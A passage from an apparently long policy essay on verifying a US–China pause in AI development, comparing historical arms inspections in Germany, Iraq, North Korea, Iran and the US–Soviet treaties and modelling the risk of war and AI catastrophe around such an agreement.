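None of these arrangements includes inspections, let alone penalties. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Another meeting between Trump and Xi was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

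Daley describes a modest next step in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it started. A jointly governed body would check the declarations against records of chip use. Both countries could still train whatever they liked, so neither would fall behind by complying, and a secret run would bring less advantage than it would during a pause. The arrangement would reach the second rung of the ladder. But Daley concedes that the country in the lead would have no reason to join if it expected even a short lead to become permanent, and Bessent's remarks suggest that some in Washington do expect this.

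### Expecting China to cheat

Many American opponents of an agreement believe China would break it. They can point to the 2015 promise by Presidents Xi and Obama not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which American officials later accused China of violating. China's government also controls its press and can order its companies to keep quiet, so it could hide a violation more easily than the United States could. Even one successful violation would be unacceptable if a breakout could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

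Coe and Vaynman's model offers an answer that does not depend on B being honest. B complies if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. They find that if inspections leaked no secrets, a deal would be possible however much B wanted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B arming at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so A would have lost nothing militarily by signing. The 2015 promise was a poor test of this because it included no inspections or agreed penalty.

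The answer is less reassuring for a pause than for the deal in the main version of their model, where only B gives up arming. In a pause A has stopped too, so even if a breach is discovered promptly, A has made less progress than it would have by racing, and it needs time to restart. The sceptics are therefore right that A should not sign based only on a promise, or on monitoring that would take a year to find a breach.

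By the same reasoning, China's willingness to admit inspectors matters more than its intentions. A closed state has more to lose from inspection, so even if Beijing meant to comply, it might refuse the access Washington needs. US officials would probably take the refusal as proof of bad faith. Coe and Vaynman argue that US officials made this mistake with Iraq. Washington itself backed away from unlimited missile inspections in the 1980s, which shows that a state can refuse access for reasons other than bad faith.

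Beijing has reason to be similarly suspicious. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of cheating. If China opened its data centres to inspectors under one American president, the next could abandon the agreement, and the United States would still have what the inspectors had learned.

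## What happened when states were inspected or disarmed

If China admitted inspectors under a deal that Washington then left, Iran would be a precedent. Iran admitted inspectors under such a deal in 2016, and in 2025 American forces attacked three of the sites that inspectors had been visiting. Iran is one of five cases that come closest to testing the agency's powers. In Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, foreign inspectors had orders to disarm a defeated state. In North Korea and Iran, the IAEA inspected and left enforcement to others. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other as equals.

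| Case | Mandate | Powers used | What inspectors found | Who acted | How long restraint lasted | Did force follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–27 | Reduce the army to treaty limits | Searches, supervised destruction | A large surplus, then hidden arms and secret training | The Allies, by prolonging an occupation | About 15 years, with evasion throughout | World war, 12 years after inspectors left |
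| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Eliminate chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and long-range missiles | Searches almost anywhere, supervised destruction | Large stocks and secret programmes, but no stockpiles by 2003 | The Security Council with sanctions, the US and UK with force | About 12 years | Strikes in 1993 and 1998, invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Check declared nuclear material, later a freeze | Visits, samples, seals and cameras | Signs of undeclared plutonium | The US, with a deal and later by stopping fuel deliveries | 8 years at the main site | No, though the US considered it |
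| Iran, 2016–26 | Check limits on uranium enrichment | Frequent visits, cameras | Compliance until 2019, then growing breaches | The US, Israel and European governments | About 3½ years | Strikes in 2025, war in 2026 |
| US and Soviet Union (later Russia), 1972–2026 | Check limits on each other's weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, visits, supervised destruction | Broad compliance with some serious violations | Each government for itself | More than 50 years, with gaps | Not between the two |

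### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023) lists further limits on munitions, recruiting and training. Officers from the victorious countries formed an Inter-Allied Military Control Commission to apply the limits on land forces. Under the treaty, the commission chose where Germany would hand over its surplus weapons, took delivery and supervised their destruction (Office of the Historian, *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*). Germany had to supply any documents the commission wanted and pay for its upkeep. The British minister Bonar Law told Parliament that the commission was "enforcing the surrender" of excess arms (Hansard, 1920).

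The commission oversaw the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and several million rifles. It also had manufacturing equipment destroyed, including thousands of gauges and tens of thousands of jigs, which guide machine tools, at the Krupp arms works, according to the Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925). The equivalent for AI would be dismantling chip factories as well as chips.

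But the officers had no troops with them and relied on German officials to let them in. General Morgan, who served on the commission, recalled men throwing stones at inspectors in one barracks and hot soup in another. In Stettin, police threw two Allied officers down the steps of the barracks they had come to inspect. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany blocked most inspections for well over a year.

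The commission met sharp resistance when it resumed general inspections in September 1924, according to its president, General Walch. In his report of February 1925, he found that Germany's military situation had changed little since 1922, according to a newspaper summary held by the National Library of New Zealand. At a factory in Wittenau, inspectors had found 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels and 17,000 for machine-gun barrels. They also reported a secret system of military training for young people. The commission kept some of its evidence secret to protect the Germans who had supplied it, according to another newspaper report from the time in the Papers Past archive. An AI agency that relied on whistleblowers might likewise be unable to show its best evidence without exposing them.

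The Allies did have a way to enforce their demands. Their troops occupied the Rhineland, and they had promised to leave the Cologne area in January 1925 if Germany was complying with the treaty. Instead, they sent Berlin a list of violations to correct and stayed about another year. Staying was a proportionate penalty that they could impose without starting a war, because their soldiers were already there, but they could use it only until they left.

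The Allies withdrew the commission in January 1927. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, Marshal Foch announced that Germany had fully complied, although he knew it had not. The magazine explained that the Allies had decided Germany was disarmed enough to keep France safe. Supervision passed to the League of Nations, which never carried out an inspection. The commission's last report stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in 1933. According to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*, the report described hidden weapons, a militarised police force and an army that trained for war. By then Germans had been practising with banned weapons in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to inspect.

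Hitler openly rejected the Versailles limits in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland the next year, and no one used force to stop him. Germany's rearmament was widely known by then, so better monitoring would probably have changed little. The earlier evasions had preserved skills and plans, but the army stayed small while the Allies might still have acted. The Allied commission could therefore disarm Germany only while governments were willing to enforce its demands, and they lost interest years before Germany became dangerous again.

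### Iraq and the search for weapons that were gone

The UN Security Council gave inspectors even broader powers in Iraq. Resolution 687, which set the terms for ending the 1991 Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, any nuclear weapons programme, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA would handle the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would handle the rest. The Council would keep an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq had disarmed.

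The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the Gulf War. Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite those inspections, and that this failure drove governments to strengthen the system. The postwar inspectors could go to undeclared sites, and they found much more. In September 1991 Iraqi troops held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it discovered documents on the nuclear weapons programme, but the team kept the documents.

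Over seven years, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that Iraq had presented as an animal-feed factory. Inspectors probably eliminated more of Iraq's banned weapons than the 1991 bombing had. They could do so because the Security Council backed them with an embargo and the threat of renewed war, neither of which inspectors would have had on their own.

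Iraq made its position worse in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying many weapons to conceal how much it once had. No inspectors were present, and Iraq kept few reliable records. When it later told the truth about what was left, it had no way to prove it. Under the MIRI agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. This rule would discourage states from destroying AI hardware in secret.

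Iraq also could not be sure that complying would end the sanctions. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it official US policy to replace Saddam Hussein's government. A penalty that continues whatever a state does gives it no reason to comply. Iraq stopped cooperating later that year, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December. The strikes hit some missile facilities, but no inspector returned for almost four years.

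In November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade, the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. It found no stockpiles and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles whose range slightly exceeded the permitted limit. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Both bodies wanted more time to resolve the remaining questions. The invasion began on 20 March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but that Saddam wanted to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

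Inspectors had therefore disarmed Iraq, but this did not prevent the war. One explanation is that Washington was too sure of its suspicions for a clean report to change its mind. Suppose a government is 90 percent certain that a state has hidden weapons, and believes inspectors would find them 80 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 64 percent certain. A second, independent search with the same result would lower that to about 26 percent, which is a reason to give inspectors more time. Another explanation is that some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam regardless, so no report could have satisfied them.

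North Korea's foreign ministry said in April 2003 that disarming through inspection leads to war instead of averting it. The country had expelled international inspectors three months earlier.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea had let the IAEA in during 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, on a single occasion in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex did not match that declaration. North Korea seemed to have separated plutonium several times, and possibly had enough for one or two bombs. The IAEA had good evidence that the declaration was wrong but did not know how wrong, much like the agency that finds unexplained electricity use at B's data centre.

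In February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites where American satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but later removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past nuclear activities.

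The United States then prepared to seek sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The United States also considered bombing Yongbyon, which could have led North Korea to shell Seoul, a city of millions within artillery range of the border. The monitors' warning was correct, and it had brought the two sides close to war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped make a settlement possible.

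Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors lived nearby to monitor them. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and eventually two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. The IAEA would find out how much plutonium North Korea had already made only when the new reactors were well under way. The United States had put off the question that started the crisis and accepted a narrower one that inspectors could answer, whether the known site was still frozen.

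On that question, the monitoring worked for eight years. North Korea also stopped work on two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and never finished them. But the freeze did not give inspectors access to the whole country. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and said its diplomats had admitted it. North Korea denied having admitted it.

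The United States and its partners responded by stopping fuel oil shipments to North Korea. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

People still disagree about who caused the agreement to collapse. Critics of the Framework say that North Korea was cheating while it collected the benefits, and the large enrichment plant it showed American visitors in 2010 supports them. Defenders reply that in 2002 the uranium programme was still years from producing a bomb, while the frozen rods held enough plutonium for several. In their view, the American response removed the most important restraint to punish a lesser danger. Both arguments seem right. For an AI pause, the case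 suggests that A needs a way to respond to violations without ending the whole agreement, particularly if the agreement is all that prevents B from using chips it already has.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead to a rush of other countries seeking nuclear weapons. That is reassuring for a treaty with almost 190 members, but if an AI pause had only two members and one left, little of it would remain.

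### Iran before and after the strikes

The 2015 deal with Iran was a better test of monitoring because it started well. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power stations, and keep only 300 kilograms of it. It also accepted cameras and broader access for inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. The deal took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

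The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, despite accurate reports that Iran was complying. Those reports did not address President Trump's objections, which were that the deal did not cover issues such as missiles and that its limits would expire. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps. In Gan's terms, Iran had resumed its programme after the other side defected, although the inspectors had been monitoring only Iran.

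Iran also cut back the monitoring. It stopped implementing the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could never restore that record. If inspectors returned and found 1,000 centrifuges, they could not tell whether Iran had made 1,000 or 3,000. A gap in the tracking of AI chips would create similar lasting uncertainty about how many a state had.

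Still, inspectors knew a good deal about the uranium. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which the agency had verified 432.9. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure.

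On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The board did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026). It had repeatedly put off that step to give Iran more time, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The delay of almost 15 months was longer than A's entire response window in Gan's main example.

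The finding probably did not cause the attack, since Israel could not have planned such a campaign overnight. It may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. But the locations of the main enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, had been public for years, so the inspections did not reveal them.

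The June attacks damaged Iran's programme. The IAEA assesses that they affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. They also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the programme. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, and an agreement reached in Cairo in September to resume inspections lasted only ten weeks. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not check whether anyone was moving the uranium.

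In September 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also restored UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure. This is the best available test of a penalty that no permanent member can veto, and the result is mixed. The procedure worked as written, but Russia and China rejected its validity, and Iran was already under heavy American sanctions. The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but the IAEA cannot tell whether it has.

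The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. In June Washington and Tehran reached an interim agreement but disagreed about what it meant. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA expected to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said visits would have to wait for a final deal. The IAEA's board finally referred Iran to the Security Council in September, with 23 of its 35 members voting in favour and China, Russia and Niger voting against. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. When the Council met to discuss Iran in October, Russia and China voted against even the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

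By mid-November the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were. Since the February attacks it had inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in June and September. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency had never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know its exact location. Iran refused normal inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. Later that month its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to the sites until it condemned the strikes (JNS, *Iran*).

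The United States did not seem to be in a hurry. Trump suggested on 12 November that a deal was unnecessary, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that economic pressure had removed the need for military action. The State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, a poor substitute for daily inspections, and Iran said the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the Americans.

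Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes the IAEA's proposal for inspectors' gradual return. Even if Iran agrees, they will have to reconstruct more than a year of missing records at damaged sites. An attack on B's data centres could similarly reduce the number of chips A knew about but leave A knowing much less about where the rest were.

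### The American and Soviet treaties

No outside agency oversaw the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and no one could have forced either country to disarm. The treaties still removed thousands of weapons, and their restraints lasted longer than those in the other cases.

The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, capped long-range missile launchers and defences against missiles, and each side checked compliance by satellite. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles and required each side to watch the other destroy them. By 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. For 13 years, each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a maximum of 185. Inspectors lived outside one missile plant in each country to monitor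 what left it.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. On a typical visit, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which the host could keep covered to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections, close to the maximum the treaty permitted, before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Baker finds that the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START have no known major failure to detect a violation.

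Egel and Vaynman list several Soviet violations of arms control agreements. The Soviet Union breached the SALT II agreement by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data that it should have shared. It also built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow. The United States still went ahead with the talks that led to the INF Treaty and START, although many Americans wanted to leave the existing treaties or refuse new ones until Moscow corrected the violations. The two sides settled the violations only in 1989.

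Egel and Vaynman conclude that neither SALT II nor the ABM Treaty collapsed because of the cheating. This is slightly too strong for SALT II. The United States never ratified it, and in 1986 the Reagan administration stopped observing its limits, citing Soviet violations among its reasons. The ABM Treaty fits their argument better. It survived the radar and ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew, after the required six months' notice, to build missile defences that the treaty banned.

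Cheating contributed to the end of the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, failed over the next five years to change Russia's behaviour, and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. The right to on-site inspections had expired in 2001, before the tests that the United States alleged. Inspections at declared sites might not have caught a secret missile, but without them each government had to judge the other mainly from its own intelligence.

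Russia refused to resume New START inspections after the pandemic and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, while promising to respect the numerical limits. Without inspections or data exchanges, Washington found it harder to check that promise. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used.

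Egel and Vaynman argue that an agreement can be worth keeping even after it has been violated. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but information from the flights helped it respond to Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. It could show that information to allies and adversaries without exposing its own spies. The United States gave up this source when it left the treaty in 2020.

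The United States could complain for years and lose little by waiting, because no single violation could win the Cold War. In the mid-1980s each side had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, and a new Soviet missile or radar did not change what would happen in an all-out war. If a few months of secret AI training could bring a decisive strategic advantage, A could not treat B's breach the way Reagan treated Krasnoyarsk. But if Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, A could be about as patient as Reagan was.

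### What these cases cannot show

The inspectors with the strongest powers worked in Germany and Iraq, which had both just lost a war. In the other cases, states that could do more damage in return were less likely to be attacked. Iran had no nuclear weapons and suffered heavy attacks. North Korea, which could devastate Seoul, received fuel oil instead. The Soviet Union could destroy the United States, which responded to Soviet violations with protests and more negotiations. Nobody has tried to impose disarmament on a state as strong as the United States or China, so there is no precedent for the enforcement agency that A and B would need.

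Comparing how often war broke out with and without inspectors would also be misleading, because governments send inspectors where they already fear a war. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are dangerous and 800 are calm, and that inspectors go to 150 of the dangerous disputes and 50 of the calm ones, reducing the risk of war in both. War could still be more common in the inspected disputes, because 75% of them were dangerous to begin with, compared with about 6% of the uninspected ones.

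| | Risk of war without inspectors | Risk of war with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous disputes | 40% | 30% |
| Calm disputes | 4% | 2% |
| All disputes together | 6% | 23% |

When all kinds of dispute are counted together, those with inspectors end in war almost four times as often as those without, even though the inspectors made every kind safer. The fact that war followed inspections in Iraq and Iran therefore does not show whether the inspections delayed a war that would have come sooner or gave an attacker a pretext.

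Selection works in the other direction for the American and Soviet treaties. The two governments agreed to limits that both could accept and left out weapons that either badly wanted or would not allow to be inspected, so their long record of restraint partly reflects which weapons they chose to limit. Downs and his colleagues' warning about shallow agreements applies here, although destroying 2,692 missiles was a substantial step.

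The five cases also provide less evidence than five independent cases would, because governments learned from earlier ones. The IAEA's failure in Iraq before 1991 made it more suspicious in North Korea in 1992. North Korea took the invasion of Iraq as a reason to keep its programme, and Iran's leaders could observe what happened to both countries. Chinese officials negotiating over AI will also know this history, including that Iraq was invaded even though it had disarmed.

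Uranium enrichment technology also changes more slowly than AI. It relies on machines whose basic design is decades old, and 440 kilograms of enriched uranium will be no more powerful next year. A limit on AI training weakens as algorithms improve, so it could stop being useful before inspectors finished a search as long as UNSCOM's, which lasted seven years.

Private companies played a part in some of these cases. Krupp was one, and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a privately run missile plant in Utah. But these firms made weapons mainly for governments, which knew what they had ordered. Most advanced AI belongs to companies that sell it to the public, move staff and ideas between projects, and may discover a new capability before any official hears of it. Inspectors in Iraq had to judge whether the government was lying, but AI inspectors would also have to judge whether a government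 knew what its companies had developed.

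## Whether oversight prevents conflict or postpones it

Inspectors spent years in both Iraq and Iran before other countries attacked. Their work may have postponed those wars, hastened them or made no difference. To compare these possibilities for an AI agency, take a fixed period, say 20 years, and ask how likely A and B are to go to war during it with and without oversight. Unless it has no effect at all, oversight could do one of four things:

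- It removes the risk if the yearly chance of war falls to practically zero and stays there, even after the agreement ends.
- It lowers the risk if war remains possible but becomes less likely over the whole period.
- It moves the risk later if war becomes less likely in the early years and correspondingly more likely afterwards, so that the total stays the same.
- It raises the risk if war becomes more likely over the whole period.

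Suppose A and B would have a 4 percent chance of going to war each year without oversight. The chance of at least one war in 20 years is then 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 percent. The table shows what could happen if an agency halves the yearly risk for ten years.

| Yearly risk of war | Outcome | War within 10 years | War within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% throughout | No oversight | 34% | 56% |
| 2% for ten years, then zero | Risk removed | 18% | 18% |
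| 2% for ten years, then 4% | Risk lowered | 18% | 46% |
| 2% for ten years, 7.9% for five, then 4% | Risk moved later | 18% | 56% |
| 2% for ten years, 10% for five, then 4% | Risk raised | 18% | 61% |

The four kinds of oversight looked the same for the first ten years, so a decade of peace under inspection is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

The measured benefit of oversight also depends on the length of the period considered. If the yearly risk returns to 4 percent after ten years and never falls again, the chance of war within 50 years is 84 percent, compared with 87 percent without oversight. Over 50 years, the agency does little more than postpone war. Preventing it would require reducing the underlying danger before the agreement ends.

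The 4 percent is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, decline to estimate the risk of war between great powers and warn against treating the Cold War as proof that it is low. In their view, the superpowers avoided war by managing a continuously high risk, sometimes only barely.

### When a delay is worth having

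Even if oversight only delays the risk of war, A and B can expect more years of peace: in the example, 14.6 out of 20, compared with 13.4 without oversight. But a war is then more likely to come in the second decade, when both countries may have much more powerful weapons. If a war in that decade would do twice as much damage as one in the first, the delay raises the expected damage by about a fifth. Delay alone is therefore a doubtful benefit when weapons are improving fast.

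A pause is worth much more if the rivals use the time to make the later years safer. They could build the monitoring equipment that inspectors lack, agree on what will happen when the pause ends, or learn how to keep control of more capable AI.

Gan's simulations suggest that when the leading country pauses alone, most of the benefit comes from the safety research it does during the pause, not from the delay. The simulations estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, not the risk of war. If both countries race at full speed, the risk is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses its research chips to serve customers, the risk is still 71 percent. If it uses those chips for safety research instead, the risk falls to 29 percent.

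### What happens to the other programme

In Gan's main example, a leader that pauses alone can wait only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so they can stop for longer. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent.

For a 24-month pause, the model's result is either 7 percent or 79 percent, depending on what happens after one country finishes, meaning it builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's main assumption is that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's programme. The alternative is that the second programme continues until it finishes too.

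| | The first to finish ends the danger from the other | Both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 99% |
| 24-month mutual pause | 7% | 79% |

The 79 percent risk of catastrophe with the pause should be compared with the 99 percent risk without it, since both figures assume that both programmes run to completion. The 80 percent risk for a race assumes that the first programme to finish ends the danger, and on that assumption the pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

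The assumption matters so much because most of the danger comes near the end of development. In the calibration, three quarters of the danger arises in the second half of the capability range, which a country racing at full speed crosses in about three months. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so if its programme runs to completion, it goes through the most dangerous stretch with much less knowledge.

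Sharing the leader's safety progress with the follower would make catastrophe much less likely. Gan tests this for a case in which the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and then both programmes run to completion. The chance of catastrophe is 94 percent if the follower relies on its own slow safety research, but 47 percent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the follower relies on its own research but is as productive as the leader, the chance is 62 percent.

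The model does not specify how the first country would end the danger from the second, except that it might use "a defensive intervention". That could mean protecting itself and others from the second country's AI, or shutting down the second programme by force or the threat of force. If it means a shutdown, the 7 percent figure leaves out a possible war, and the pause has postponed the conflict until one side finishes. A and B would need to agree on the future of the second programme before they restarted, while neither could yet dictate terms.

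These probabilities also assume that both countries keep to the pause throughout, although in the main example the deterrent against cheating becomes too weak before month 24. They start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a single country's full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, a race ends in catastrophe 87 percent of the time. A 24-month mutual pause lowers this to 26 percent, compared with 7 percent under the 18-month assumption. A pause still reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the inputs.

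### How a finding could lead to an attack

Safer technology would not by itself keep the peace, because A might attack before the pause had made the technology safer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine why an adversary of the United States might start a preventive war over AI. It would fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to threaten the adversary's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". But the adversary may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is on track to gain it, or that the United States would use it this way.

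The same reasoning applies to A when the agency investigates B's data centre. Suppose A puts the chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage at 50 percent. If it can, A sees a 50 percent chance that B is on track to gain that advantage, and if B gains it, a 50 percent chance that B would use it to destroy A as an independent state. The overall chance of disaster is then 12.5 percent. Suppose also that A would attack only if this chance were above 20 percent. If the agency accurately reports a serious secret breach, A might become 90 percent sure that B is on track. That would raise the chance of disaster to 22.5 percent, so the accurate report would lead A to attack. A report that the breach was small could have the opposite effect.

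Oversight could weaken two of the reasons Rendall and colleagues give for doubting that a state would attack a rival's AI programme: that governments would see the technology as science fiction, and that the rival's activity would look harmless. Governments would be unlikely to create an agency to control a technology they didn't take seriously, and an official finding would document that the activity was a violation. The other reasons, the rival's nuclear weapons and the chance that an attack would fail, would still apply.

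Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, among those who think it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely.

However, the alternative to oversight may be a race, which carries what Rendall and colleagues call a "triple risk". A racing country could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI. They expect a race to make war more likely in several ways. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. A race would also raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

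An agency that counted both sides' chips would make it harder for either to be overconfident. This could make war less likely overall, even if war became more likely after the agency reported a serious breach. The overall effect would depend largely on how often it had to report one. That is a reason to give the agency enough power to deter breaches, but enforcement can also start a war, because one side may fight to keep chips it believes it needs for its own defence.

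### What both sides have when a pause ends

The end of an agreement can be dangerous even if nobody has broken it. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so after a 24-month pause both countries have 16 times as much as at the start. The leader could then complete in 6.5 months the development that would have taken 18 months without a pause. After a 36-month pause, it would need about 3.6 months.

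Each country would therefore have much less time to notice what its rival was doing, consult its allies and negotiate. The country that expected to lose the renewed race would also know in advance when it would restart. As in Powell's example of a shift in power, that country might prefer to fight while it was still relatively strong. The yearly risk of war could then rise above its original level, as in the table's third kind of oversight, which only postpones the risk.

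The pause could lower the chance of losing control of AI but raise the chance of a war over the restart. A and B could reduce that risk of war by freezing their stocks of chips during the pause, or by restarting in stages while inspectors keep working. Either measure would make the end of the agreement less sudden, though a country confident of winning might not accept it.

### Whether a leader could promise restraint

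The country likely to finish first could also promise its rival not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest think such promises are hard to believe because a country that gained overwhelming power would have less to lose by breaking its word. Its leaders might also change, or become more aggressive once they had that power.

A public promise has some value because breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. But voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant state would care less what other states thought of it. Spending a lot of money now to show good intentions would be even less convincing, because an aggressive state has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack and so would pay just as readily.

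A deposit might work better. The leading country would hand over valuable assets, get them back if it kept its promise and lose them if it did not. An international agency seems a natural holder. But the deposit would have to be so large that losing it would outweigh the gain from dominating the world. Patell and Guest count deposits among the more promising signals but acknowledge that states have little experience with them.

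The strongest reassurance would be AI that could not help its owner dominate another country, or that refused to. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A suspicious rival would also have to confirm that the leader had no secret models and that its existing models would not help build a more dangerous successor. Inspectors already find much the same checks difficult, so the agency would need very good monitoring to make promises of restraint more credible.

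Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to demonstrate if the rival is certain that the leader will gain powerful new capabilities, and easier if the rival is unsure. In the example with the 20 percent threshold, B could avert an attack without convincing A that it was harmless. If A put the chance that B would abuse its advantage at 40 percent instead of 50, the chance of disaster would fall from 22.5 to 18 percent, and A would not attack. If A expected to catch up within a few years, the reassurance would need to last only that long.

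### Peace talks that encourage arming

Governments may also behave differently before a dispute if they expect someone to settle it. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two countries that dispute a prize worth 1. Each country first decides in secret whether to pay for arms. Both then state how much of the prize they want, and they go to war if their demands add up to more than 1. War destroys part of the prize. If only one country has armed, it will probably win; otherwise, each has an even chance.

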